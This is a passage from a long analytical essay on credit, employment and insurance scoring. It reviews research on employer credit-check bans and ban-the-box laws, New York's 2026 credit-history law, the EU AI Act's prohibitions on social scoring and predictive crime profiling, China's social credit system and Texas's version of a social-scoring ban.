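The rules do even less for people in an insurance pool that breaks up. When an insurer starts charging its 500 high-risk customers $3,000 instead of $2,000, each of them may receive a correct notice based on a correct file. More accurate data would help the insurer separate them from the others. A right to see one's own score could speed up the breakup, because low-risk customers would learn that they are overpaying and look for another insurer.

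Someone who did miss a payment could receive accurate notices from a lender, a landlord and a car insurer within a month. The European right to contest a decision offers her slightly more, since a reviewer might accept that a hospital bill explains the missed payment. But the reviewer may also conclude that people with hospital bills default as often as others who miss payments, and refuse her again.

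### When disclosure helps and when it invites gaming

Letting people see the data about them does a scorer little harm. The woman with a stranger's missed payment in her file can spot it without knowing how many points it took off her score, and knowing what is in her file doesn't tell her how to fake a better one. Explaining the weights gives people more help in gaming the score. Even so, in the Kenyan phone experiment, publishing the rule only modestly reduced the performance of a scoring model that took gaming into account.

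An explanation can also encourage the wrong kind of effort. If the lender tells the woman to use less than half her credit limit, she may get the limit raised instead of repaying her debt. Having to explain a score may therefore push a lender to base it on characteristics worth improving, such as how much people owe.

Explanations given to separate applicants can also be combined to reveal the scoring rule. The toy scorecard has only nine point values, so a credit-advice firm that collected enough refusal letters could work out most of them. Its customers would then know most of the rule, while other applicants would know only what their own letters told them. If a rule is likely to leak anyway, publishing it is fairer to people who can't afford advice.

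Disclosure can also distort people's behaviour when it gives too little detail. In experiments by Goergen and colleagues, one sentence saying that an AI would assess them led people to describe themselves as more analytical, although nobody had told them that this would help. Many of the new American notices will contain that sentence. From October 2027, Connecticut will also require employers using such tools to tell applicants what kinds of personal data the tool analyses and how it assesses them. Some applicants will use this information to polish their answers, but fewer should tailor them to criteria that the tool doesn't use.

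## What happens when a score, or some of its data, is banned from use?

Disclosure rules let an employer use a score or a credit report as long as it tells the applicant. Some laws forbid the use altogether. An employer that loses this information still has to choose somebody, so it relies more on what it can still see, such as education, experience or race. Economists call this signal substitution, and it can hurt the people a ban was meant to help.

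### Losing the chance to show a clean record

Suppose 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B apply for jobs, and 10% of group A and 30% of group B have a bad mark on file. An employer that wants to avoid people with marks considers 900 applicants from group A and 700 from group B. Then a law hides the marks. The employer now judges applicants by their group's average and rejects anyone with more than a 20% chance of having a mark, so it considers everyone in group A and nobody in group B. The ban has helped the 100 people in group A with marks, done nothing for the 300 in group B with marks, and shut out the 700 people in group B with clean records.

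American employers may not judge applicants by race, though some do so without admitting or noticing it. Lawful substitutes can have a similar effect. Suppose each group has 1,000 people and the employer asks for a degree instead, which 40% of group A and 20% of group B have. Group B's share of the people considered falls from 44% (700 of 1,600) to 33% (200 of 600).

A ban can hurt a group even if its members are as good as other applicants and the employer has no prejudice. *Deleting a Signal* (Bartik and Nelson, 2025) shows that a ban harms people for whom the banned information was precise compared with the information employers can still use. Bartik and Nelson estimate that the noise in interviews and other screening tools has a standard deviation about 60% higher for Black applicants than for white ones.

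To see why this matters, measure ability in standard deviations from the average, and suppose the two groups are equally able. An employer that knows how noisy each signal is should estimate an applicant's ability as

estimate = sum of (signal / noise²) / (1 + sum of (1 / noise²)).

Suppose a Black and a white applicant both interview two standard deviations above average, and their credit reports are equally good. The credit reports have a noise of 1 for both applicants, while the interview has a noise of 1 for the white applicant and 1.6 for the Black applicant. With both signals, the employer estimates the white applicant's ability at 1.33 and the Black applicant's at 1.16. If credit reports are banned and the employer has only the interview, the estimates fall to 1.00 and 0.56. An employer that hires anyone above 0.8 would hire both applicants before the ban and only the white applicant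 afterwards. The employer gives less weight to the Black applicant's interview, so its estimate of her ability is closer to average. A bad interview would also lower its estimate of a Black applicant less, but that doesn't help when the employer hires only people well above average.

### Who gained when states banned credit checks

Between 2007 and 2013, bans on employers' use of credit reports took effect in ten American states. Most bans exempted jobs in finance, and many exempted managers and police officers. Because the bans started at different times, economists could compare states with and without a ban, before and after it took effect.

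Ballance, Clifford and Shoag, in *No More Credit Score*, used a 5% sample of American credit files to find census tracts (neighbourhoods of a few thousand people) where the average score was below 620, and government records to count how many residents had jobs. After a ban, employment in these tracts rose by roughly 4% to 7% compared with similar tracts elsewhere. The gains were in jobs paying more than $15,000 a year, and were largest in government. Employment in finance, which most bans exempted, did not change.

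Low-score neighbourhoods in states with bans might have been recovering for some other reason, so the researchers also examined commuting across state borders. Connecticut, for example, had a ban, but neighbouring Massachusetts did not. If bans help people with poor credit get work, residents of low-score tracts in Massachusetts should become more likely to work in Connecticut, compared with residents of other nearby tracts. Across all such borders, the number of people commuting from low-score tracts into states with bans rose by about 5% to 8%.

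Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison (2021), in *Who Benefits from Bans on Employer Credit Checks?*, followed individuals instead of neighbourhoods, using a national survey that recorded people's work week by week from 2008 to 2013. The survey did not include credit files, so their proxy for poor credit was unemployed people's reports that their household had recently failed to meet essential expenses. In a separate survey, 57% of people who found it very difficult to pay their bills had subprime scores, compared with 19% of others.

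After a ban, the rate at which these people found jobs rose by 28%, which would shorten an average search by about seven weeks. The effect appeared only among people whose last job was of a kind the ban covered. They were also about 13 percentage points less likely to lose a new job involuntarily in the first year. If credit reports had helped employers screen out unsuitable workers, more of the new hires should have lost their jobs. The survey would probably miss rare but costly events, such as embezzlement.

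### Who lost

In tracts with average scores between 630 and 650, just above the tracts that gained, Ballance and colleagues found that employment fell relative to tracts with good scores. They also analysed 74 million online job advertisements. In low-score cities in states with bans, the share asking for a college degree rose by about five percentage points, or 22%, and the average experience requested rose by about three months, or 26%.

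After the bans, Black workers' unemployment rose by about one percentage point relative to white workers'. The researchers suggest this is because degrees are a less favourable signal for Black applicants than credit scores are. Neighbourhoods with more Black residents have fewer graduates for every person with a score above 620. Bartik and Nelson found larger effects, estimating that bans lowered Black job-seekers' rate of finding work by three percentage points and raised newly hired Black workers' rate of involuntary job loss by four points.

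Employers also advertised fewer jobs in occupations where credit checks were banned. Cortés, Glover and Tasci (2019), in *The Unintended Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans for Labor Markets*, compared occupations covered by a ban with exempt ones in the same county, and with the same occupations in other states. Vacancies in the covered occupations fell by 5.5% relative to the others. The fall was larger in counties with many subprime borrowers, and smaller in occupations that usually need a degree, where employers had another way to judge applicants.

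| Study | Whom or what it measures | Main result of a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Ballance and colleagues | neighbourhoods by average score; workers by race | more work below 620, less at 630–650; Black unemployment up 1 point relative to white |
| Friedberg and colleagues | unemployed people short of money | job-finding rate up 28% |
| Bartik and Nelson | job-seekers by race | Black job-finding rate down 3 points |
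| Cortés and colleagues | job advertisements by occupation | vacancies down 5.5% relative to exempt jobs |

### Why the studies seem to disagree

The studies disagree mostly because they measured different groups. Bans seem to have moved jobs between people without changing the total much, so a study of people in financial trouble finds a gain and a study of Black workers finds a loss. None of the studies reliably measures the effect on Black people who are behind on their bills, who belong to both groups. Friedberg and colleagues had too few Black job-seekers in states with bans to measure effects by race.

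Small losses spread over many people are also hard to detect. Friedberg and colleagues calculate that their result implies a rise in employment of about two percentage points among people in financial trouble. These people are 18% of the labour force, so a fall of less than half a point among everyone else would cancel the gain. They found no significant change in that larger group, but could not rule out a loss of that size.

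The studies of neighbourhoods and vacancies also have weaknesses. Under one of their definitions, Ballance and colleagues counted a tract as low-score if more than 38% of its people scored below 620, so a resident of such a tract may have good credit. The 5.5% fall in vacancies is relative to exempt jobs, so part of it could come from employers advertising more exempt jobs.

It is harder to explain how the bans raised job-finding by 28% when they seem to have stopped few credit checks. In data from Equifax, one of the three big credit bureaus, the number of checks fell by only 7% to 11%. Ballance and colleagues warn, however, that these data are noisy and may not represent all employers.

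The effect of credit-check bans on employment also contrasts with the finding by Dobbie and colleagues that deleting an old bankruptcy flag had no such benefit. Friedberg and colleagues point out that a ban also hides recent missed payments and debts in collection. In a 2012 survey, between 31% and 61% of employers, depending on the type of job, named debts in collection as the most important item on a credit report, while only 3% to 17% named bankruptcy. Bos and colleagues found that more recent defaults kept people out of work in Sweden, with effects similar in size to those of the bans.

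### Would workers vote for a ban?

Politicians who support banning employer credit checks often say the checks create a poverty trap, because a person with bad credit can't get the job she needs to repair it. Corbae and Glover (2024), in *Employer Credit Checks*, built a mathematical model of the trap to weigh its harm against the benefits of checking.

In the model, about two-thirds of workers are patient. They repay their debts when they can, and put effort into becoming more productive. The rest do neither. Employers can't see who is patient, but credit records are a partial guide, so employers create more jobs for people with good records. A patient worker who defaults after an unlucky expense looks like an impatient one. The worst-placed tenth of productive job-seekers can expect to search for at least 5.5 weeks, compared with 3.6 weeks if employers could see how productive they were.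 They cannot improve their records while they search, because the unemployed in the model don't borrow and so have nothing to repay.

A ban removes the trap by giving everyone the same chance of finding work.

| | Productive workers | Less productive workers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding a job in a month, with credit checks | 49.1% | 38.8% |
| Chance after a ban | 46.8% | 46.8% |
| Change in average time out of work | 2 days longer | 13 days shorter |
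| Change in welfare, as a share of monthly spending | −0.53% | +0.91% |

Only 40% of people gain from the ban on employer credit checks, so it would lose a referendum. But a worker about to enter the labour market, who doesn't yet know which type she will be, gains the equivalent of 1.6% of her monthly spending. She will start unemployed and with a short credit record, which is when credit checks do the most harm. Economists make a similar argument for insurance pools, which protect people against turning out to be a high risk.

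The ban also gives people less reason to repay their debts, since a default no longer makes it harder to find a job. In the model this effect is tiny, raising the average interest rate from 1.17% to 1.18% a month. In real credit files, Corbae and Glover found a larger effect among people with above-average scores. After a ban, those one standard deviation above average became 1.1 percentage points more likely to fall behind on a debt.

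Corbae and Glover set one of their model's parameters so that a ban would produce nearly the same rise in job-finding that Friedberg and colleagues found, so the agreement between them is not independent support for either. The model's conclusion about efficiency also depends on the assumption that people with bad credit records tend to be less productive. Corbae and Glover base this partly on a survey in which people who had fallen behind on debts earned about 20% less than similar workers who had not. But low pay can also cause people to fall behind. Studies inside particular firms have found little relationship between credit reports and job performance. If that is true in general, employers lose little from a ban, and the case for one is stronger than the model implies.

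### New York's ban

New York State's ban took effect on 18 April 2026. According to the law firm Littler, it follows a similar New York City law from 2015 and makes New York the eleventh state to restrict credit checks. (That count leaves out Delaware, which economists usually include.)

The New York State Senate bill *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) bars employers from requesting or using an applicant's credit history. This covers credit reports, scores and anything the employer learns by asking the applicant about late payments, debts or bankruptcies, so a firm can't replace the report with a question at the interview. Credit bureaus may not supply the information for jobs the law covers. State and city agencies may not use credit history to decide who gets a licence, though they can still consider unpaid taxes and fines.

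The exemptions are narrower than those in many earlier laws. An employer can still check some people, such as police officers, those who need security clacks, those with regular access to trade secrets, and those who will have power to sign for $10,000 or more of other people's money or to change the employer's digital security systems. The law specifies that a customer list is not a trade secret, so an employer can't use one to justify checking its sales staff. An applicant who wins a case can get compensation and legal fees, and punitive damages if the employer broke the law wilfully, according to JD Supra's *New York Employers Beware*.

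The bill doesn't limit what employers may use instead. A firm that used to reject applicants with debts in collection can ask for a degree, as many firms in other states seem to have done.

### Criminal records and "ban the box"

"Ban the box" laws remove the question about criminal convictions from job application forms. Unlike a credit-check ban, they usually let the employer ask later.

Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, tested laws in New Jersey and New York City that bar employers from asking about criminal records on job applications. They sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men before and after the laws took effect. They randomly varied whether each applicant had a typically Black or white name and whether he had a conviction. Employers that asked about convictions were 63% more likely to call back a man without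 one.

When employers removed the box asking about criminal convictions from job applications, racial discrimination increased. White applicants had received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants at these firms, and afterwards they received 43% more. Black applicants with no conviction could no longer say so on the form. Agan and Starr think employers were overestimating the difference in conviction rates between Black and white men. Their experiment measured only callbacks, but Doleac and Hansen found that employment among young Black men without a college degree also fell after laws banned the box.

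People with convictions gained little in return. Friedberg and colleagues cite two studies that found no rise in employment for this group, and attribute this to the delay. An employer that learns of a conviction at the second interview can still reject the applicant. Before that, it chooses whom to interview without knowing who has a record, and it is most tempted to guess at that stage.

### Hiding defaults from lenders

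Lenders also guess when they lose information. In 2012 Chile made its credit bureaus stop reporting the defaults of 2.8 million people, about a fifth of its adults. *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, by Liberman, Neilson and colleagues, compares models' predictions of which bank customers would default, with and without the deleted records. Deleting the records lowered predicted risk most for poorer people with defaults and short borrowing histories. It raised predicted risk most for poorer people with short histories who had never defaulted, because lenders could no longer tell them apart from those who had.

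The researchers found that people whose estimated risk fell borrowed 11.8% more, while people whose estimated risk rose borrowed 6.4% less. The second group did much more of the borrowing, so total borrowing fell by 3.5%. One of the researchers, Seth Zimmerman, concluded in Chicago Booth's *Why Wiping People's Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable* that policies restricting information often "hurt the kinds of people you intend to help". The defaulters the Chilean law was meant to help did get more credit, but the people who lost credit were mostly their neighbours with clean records.

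In 2017, the US credit bureaus removed court judgments over debts and other public records, except bankruptcies, from credit reports. According to *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets*, people who had a public record removed became 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card within a year, and their card limits rose by 6%. Among people who had never had such a record, credit shifted from groups in which the records had been common to groups in which they had been rare.

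Medical debt may be different, because it predicts loan repayment less well. People rarely choose to fall ill, and many medical bills go unpaid because of disputes with insurers. In 2014 the CFPB found that people with medical debts in collection were typically as creditworthy as others who scored about ten points higher. In 2022 and 2023, the three big credit bureaus voluntarily removed medical debts from credit reports if they were paid, less than a year old or under $500.

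In January 2025 the CFPB adopted a rule to remove the remaining medical debt, about $49 billion, from the credit files of 15 million people. Industry groups sued, and after the change of government the CFPB joined them in asking the court to cancel the rule. A federal judge in Texas did so in July 2025, ruling that the agency had exceeded its powers. Some states, including New York and Colorado, have their own bans on reporting medical debt. In October 2025 the CFPB published its view that federal law overrides such bans.

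Removing small medical debts from credit reports seems to have had little effect, good or bad. Duarte, Fonseca and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Deleting Medical Debt from Consumer Credit Reports*, compared people with medical debts just under and just over the $500 cutoff for removal, and found no meaningful improvement in access to credit. The small debts had added almost nothing to predictions of default, so lenders had no reason to treat other people worse after the removal.

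### When does a ban work?

Banning the use of a mark that predicts little does little harm to other people, but it helps only if decision-makers were giving the mark too much weight. Lenders check their models against repayments, so they probably notice when a kind of debt is uninformative. Employers rarely check whether the people they rejected would have done well. Credit checks in hiring are therefore a better target for a ban than small medical debts in lending, if the firm-level evidence is right that credit reports are poor predictors of how people work.

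An employer that wrongly believes a mark is informative will still look for a substitute when the mark is banned, and its mistaken belief can do as much damage as a correct one. If it thinks that 30% of group B are dishonest when only 10% are, hiding the records will lead it to suspect the whole group. Publishing evidence that a mark is useless would reduce employers' belief in it as well as its use, and they might then feel less need to replace it.

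Bans work better when decision-makers have little left from which to guess the banned information. Ballance and colleagues cite a study by Goldin and Rouse (2000) of orchestras that hid applicants' sex by putting a screen between the musicians and the judges. More women got jobs. The judges could still hear how well applicants played, which was what they were hiring for, and could judge women this way as well as men. Recruiters who lose access to credit reports have no equally direct measure of what they are selecting for. Neither do British insurers, which may no longer ask a customer's sex but can offer pension options that attract men and women differently.

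When a banned score or piece of data has good substitutes, someone has to police their use. This is easier with insurers than with employers, because many American states review insurers' pricing formulas. Washington State's brief ban on credit information in insurance removed most of the gap in premiums between people with high and low credit scores. Hiring has no such formula to inspect, but American law limits one of the main substitutes, the diploma requirement. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer could not require a high-school diploma if the requirement disproportionately excluded Black applicants and was not related to the job. Applicants can still use that principle, although federal agencies have stopped giving it priority.

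A regulator could also repeat Agan and Starr's experiment whenever a ban takes effect, sending matched applications to employers to see whether the gap in callbacks grows. New York's law requires a report within two years, but only on how often employers use the exemptions. The report does not have to cover whether employers respond to the ban by asking for more degrees or calling back fewer Black applicants.

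## What do laws against social scoring forbid?

New York's law bans the use of credit history in hiring. The EU's ban on social scoring, which is part of the AI Act, doesn't specify a type of information or decision. Under it, nobody may use an AI score, even an accurate one, to treat people worse in a part of life unrelated to the one the data came from, or in a way that is unjustified or out of proportion to what they did.

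EU lawmakers had China in mind when they banned social scoring. Genicot's *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era* quotes the EU commissioner Thierry Breton, who said that China used social scoring to control individuals. The Commission first proposed to ban social scoring only by public authorities, and the Council and the Parliament extended the ban to private organisations. Europeans had worried about scoring long before then. In 1970 the French health ministry designed GAMIN, a system that used doctors' certificates and facts such as the parents' occupation to identify children at risk of disability. It could lead to compulsory referral to special education, and it was most likely to flag children from the poorest families. The outcry helped bring about a 1978 French law against decisions made solely by computer, and the European right to contest automated decisions descends from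 that law.

### Whom and what the ban covers

The ban, Article 5(1)(c) of the act, applies both to companies that sell a scoring system and to organisations that use one. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the ban covers a system only if it evaluates or classifies people over a period of time, using their social behaviour or their known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. The resulting score must also lead, or be capable of leading, to one of the two forbidden kinds of bad treatment.

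Most scores of people easily meet the first of these requirements. Social behaviour includes paying debts, volunteering and obeying traffic rules, and personal characteristics include income, address, health and type of car. The score can be a number, a ranking or a label. The phrase "over a certain period of time" mainly excludes a one-off rating from a single setting. The ban could apply to a system that used weeks of camera and motion-sensor data from a refugee camp to estimate which migrants might abscond.

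The European Commission also reads "treatment" broadly. Singling someone out for an extra fraud inspection counts, even if it does her no further harm, and rewarding some people can count as treating the rest worse. The ban can apply even if the score comes from a different organisation. It can also apply when an employee signs off on the decision, provided that the score plays a sufficiently important role in it. Unlike the EU's rule on automated decisions, the ban has no exception for people who consent.

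The ban applies only to AI systems, however. The European Commission has published separate guidelines on what counts as one, and lawyers disagree about whether older statistical methods qualify. A scorecard built with logistic regression, which a clerk could apply by adding up points, may not be AI under the act. The ban would then not apply, however badly somebody used the score.

### Why ordinary credit scoring stays legal

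A lender that refuses the woman with 100 points on the toy scorecard treats her worse because of her past behaviour, but both the data and the decision concern borrowing. The act's preamble says that the ban should not affect lawful evaluations for a specific purpose, and the European Commission gives credit scoring as an example. Credit scoring stays legal if it relies on income, expenses and other financial circumstances and follows consumer law.

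The EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 requires lenders to use relevant and accurate financial information, and only as much as the size and risk of the loan justify. They may not use data from social networks or sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The European Commission says that a credit agency would break the ban on social scoring if its AI system used unrelated personal characteristics to decide who gets a housing loan.

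Genicot argues that a score becomes "social" only through the way somebody uses it, so the ban could reach many existing scores. In its guidelines, the Commission holds that authorities should read the bans narrowly, because breaking them brings the act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The two positions are closer than they seem, but where they agree they are not independent, because Genicot shared a draft with the officials writing the guidelines, who reproduced some of its statements. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the ban means.

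### A welfare office, an insurer and a landlord

The two kinds of forbidden treatment are alternatives, so a score that leads to either one is illegal.

| Use of an AI score | Bad treatment in an unrelated context? | Unjustified or disproportionate treatment? |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare office flags fraud from social media | Yes | Depends on what follows the flag |
| Insurer sets prices by credit history | Probably | Unclear |
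| Landlord uses a shared tenant score | Not if it covers only renting | Possibly, if the debt is trivial |

The clearest case is a welfare agency that estimates the probability of benefit fraud from behaviour on social platforms, a spouse's nationality or performance at work, which the European Commission gives as an example of a banned practice. Such an agency uses holiday photographs that claimants posted for friends to decide whom to investigate. It could still score claimants on data that it lawfully collected and that are relevant to their eligibility, such as declared income. Whether the treatment is also disproportionate depends on how the agency responds to a flag. Sending a letter to ask for a payslip is a mild response, but stopping a family's benefit before anyone has checked is not.

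The Commission describes the forbidden data as having "no apparent connection" to fraud, which leaves open whether a statistical correlation counts as a connection. If claimants who post at certain hours committed fraud twice as often, a statistician would call posting times relevant, but an ordinary claimant would not see the connection. American legislators raised the same problem when insurers told them that credit scores predicted insurance claims but could not convincingly explain why. If prediction alone made data relevant, any accurate score would pass, and the condition would have almost no effect. The wording suggests that the connection must also make sense to people.

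The closest example to the insurer's case is a life insurance company that obtains spending and other financial information from a bank and uses AI to refuse customers or raise their premiums. The Commission treats this as banned when the information is irrelevant to eligibility for the insurance. A home insurer that bought credit histories would be doing something similar. It could reply that there is some evidence that low scorers cost more in claims, and that the Commission itself calls risk scoring an essential part of insurance. An insurer that raises a driver's premium because a device in her car recorded speeding is less likely to be breaking the law, since speeding is plainly linked to crashes. The credit-based price is probably illegal if a court follows the life insurance example, but an insurer would have a serious defence, especially if national law allowed it to use the data.

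The Commission's guidelines give no example involving a landlord. A score built only from rent payments and tenancy disputes uses data from a related context, because both the data and the decision concern renting. Shopping habits or social media posts would come from an unrelated context. Even when the data is related, the treatment may be disproportionate. For example, a tenant may have won most of her rent dispute but have a judgment on file for the small part she still owes. One landlord who turns her away does her limited harm, but if every landlord in the city buys the same score, she may find nowhere to live. Because the ban also covers the company selling the score, an authority could in principle weigh the combined effect of all those refusals. The Commission does not discuss this, and each landlord would argue that he is not responsible for the other refusals.

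The Commission expects whoever sells or uses a system to show during an inspection that the data are related and the treatment is justified. This helps people who have been scored, because they rarely know what went into the score.

### Predicting a person's crimes

Article 5(1)(d) separately bans AI systems that use only profiling or an assessment of personality traits to estimate the risk that somebody will commit a crime. The reason given in the act's preamble is that people should be judged on what they have done, not on what an AI predicts they will do. Police may not, for example, use AI to predict who is likely to commit terrorism from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status alone. The European Commission thinks the ban probably also covers a police tool that rates children as future offenders because a sibling or friend has a high rating.

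The word "solely" greatly limits the ban, which does not apply when AI supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. One of the Commission's examples of a legal use is a judge deciding on pretrial detention with the help of a tool trained on criminal histories, age group, income and employment. A tool like COMPAS could therefore probably remain in use, even if its questions included whether a defendant's father had been in prison. The Commission requires anything considered besides the profile to be "real, substantial and meaningful", to stop police from adding a token fact.

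The ban does not cover predictions about places unless police use them to rate a person, for example by counting her address in a high-crime area against her. Police can therefore still send patrols wherever past records show the most crime, though those records may mainly reflect where police patrolled before. The ban also does not cover predictions of administrative offences, so it might not have applied to the Dutch tax authority's model, which predicted incorrect benefit claims.

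### From law on paper to inspections

Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. From that day people could ask a national court to stop a banned practice, but authorities could not yet impose fines. The rules on fines and on setting up national authorities followed on 2 August 2025, and *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, by the privacy think tank FPF, dates enforcement from then. But according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the rules for enforcing the bans applied only from 2 August 2026, and countries were still choosing their authorities that May. The dates differ because the act's chapter on penalties took effect a year before its chapter on market surveillance. The EU's delay to the duties on high-risk systems did not affect the bans.

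The Commission's AI Office, national authorities and the EU's data protection supervisor share enforcement of the AI Act, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Each country decides whether and how far its public bodies can be fined. This matters for a ban aimed largely at governments, because a welfare office in one country may face a fine that a welfare office in another does not.

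There has been little enforcement so far. FPF's analysis from early 2026 found that no authority had announced any action over social scoring. Denmark's digital agency enforces five of the act's bans, including this one, while the country's data protection authority handles crime prediction (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*). In September 2026, the digital agency announced that it had completed its first inspections for banned practices, which covered telemarketing and other sectors (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026)).

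Older laws have done more than the AI Act to stop this kind of scoring. The Dutch data protection authority found that the tax administration had no legal basis for a register of fraud signals that drew on its own records, other public bodies and third parties. FPF points out that using data for a purpose unrelated to the one they were collected for will often break data protection law, regardless of the AI Act. Poland's system for scoring unemployed people, which resembles another of the Commission's examples of banned scoring, ended after a ruling that it was unconstitutional, years before the AI Act existed.

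### What China's system does

China's government announced its Social Credit System in 2014. In practice the name covers several separate things, and there is no single national score for every citizen, although many Western accounts describe one. Genicot describes the system as far from fully implemented.

Blacklists are the part of China's social credit system that affects individuals most. The Supreme People's Court publishes a list of people who have not complied with court judgments, and those on it cannot buy plane tickets or seats on high-speed trains. A much larger part of the system concerns companies. Regulators pool records of firms' tax, food safety or environmental violations and inspect the worst offenders more often. Some cities have also tried scoring residents. Rongcheng, in Shandong province, started each resident with 1,000 points and added or deducted points for conduct.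 In 2019 the national planning agency said that cities could use such scores to reward people but not to punish them.

Official policy has since moved towards tighter rules for credit records and punishments. In March 2025 the Communist Party's central office and the State Council's general office issued guidelines with 23 measures, covering government bodies, companies, social organisations, individuals and the courts. They call for a unified national system of credit records and for punishments to have a basis in law or central policy. A State Council plan that June made it easier for people and firms to clear their records after putting things right, and set shorter publication periods for less serious misconduct. Local officials may not always follow these central policies.

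The EU's ban would miss much of this system. It does not normally cover scores given to companies. It might not cover the court's blacklist either, because a list of people who have not obeyed a judgment involves no prediction and need not involve AI. Yet barring a debtor from a train plainly punishes them in an unrelated part of life. The ban fits the city scores better. The closest fit is a hypothetical system that the Commission describes, in which a government rates citizens on their friendships, purchases and punctuality in paying bills, and low scorers struggle to rent a flat or find a job.

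### The Texas version

Texas copied the European wording, but its ban is narrower. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids government bodies to use AI to give people a social score that leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. It adds a ban on scores that infringe a right under the constitution or other law. The body must have intended to assign a social score or something similar, so a welfare office could argue that it only meant to detect fraud. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and people who have been scored cannot sue under it. This part of the law does not cover insurers, lenders or landlords.

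### Which classification harms the EU ban reaches

The EU ban protects people whom accuracy rules cannot help. A claimant whose posts correctly mark her as a likely fraudster has no error to dispute, but the office handling her claim still may not use them. The ban also limits the use of a person's record from one part of life in another. Fourcade and Healy thought this kind of use gave scores their power over life chances. The ban leaves people freer to behave as they like, since a borrower need not worry that a lender will mark her down for what she posts.

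This protection has drawbacks. Someone with a thin credit file might have qualified for a loan if the lender could consider other parts of her life, and an organisation that loses one kind of data may rely more on a cruder substitute. The ban may also cover some useful scores. The Commission's examples of banned scoring include an agency that scores families on parents' mental health, unemployment and conduct in many settings, and takes children away even over missed doctors' appointments. In the successful American trial of child-protection scores, by contrast, teams used the scores to decide which reports to investigate. A European agency that wanted to copy the trial would have to show that each kind of data was relevant and keep its response proportionate.

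The disproportion condition covers cases like that of the Dutch mother who had to repay €12,000 because she could not prove €200 of her costs. The Commission's example of a tax authority that profiles child benefit recipients closely resembles the Dutch case. The ban would have stopped the Dutch authority from using its score, but the authority could still have applied the repayment rule to parents it found in other ways.

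Most price differences within one market remain legal. When an insurer splits its pool and charges high-risk customers $3,000 instead of $2,000, it may use data about the insured risk for an insurance decision. Whether the price is proportionate depends on what it is compared with. The act compares the treatment with the person's behaviour and its gravity, and forgetting one payment is not grave. Insurers and lenders compare the price with expected losses, which can be high for a group of people who each did something minor. The Commission's speeding example fits both comparisons, because speeding is both blameworthy and risky. If courts read the act literally, many ordinary prices would be open to challenge, which is hard to reconcile with its assurance that lawful credit and insurance scoring may continue.

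These laws are also likely to allow self-fulfilling scores. The lender that overcharged group B used lending data for a lending decision, and the defaults that followed would make its price look justified to an inspector. The price could count as "unjustified", but only if somebody first showed that it had caused the extra defaults.

Gaming remains a problem wherever a score is legal. If a lender raises its cut-off to allow for gaming, creditworthy applicants may also have to pay to raise their scores. An applicant who is refused has no grounds for complaint under the ban, because the lender used related data and its decision matches her score.
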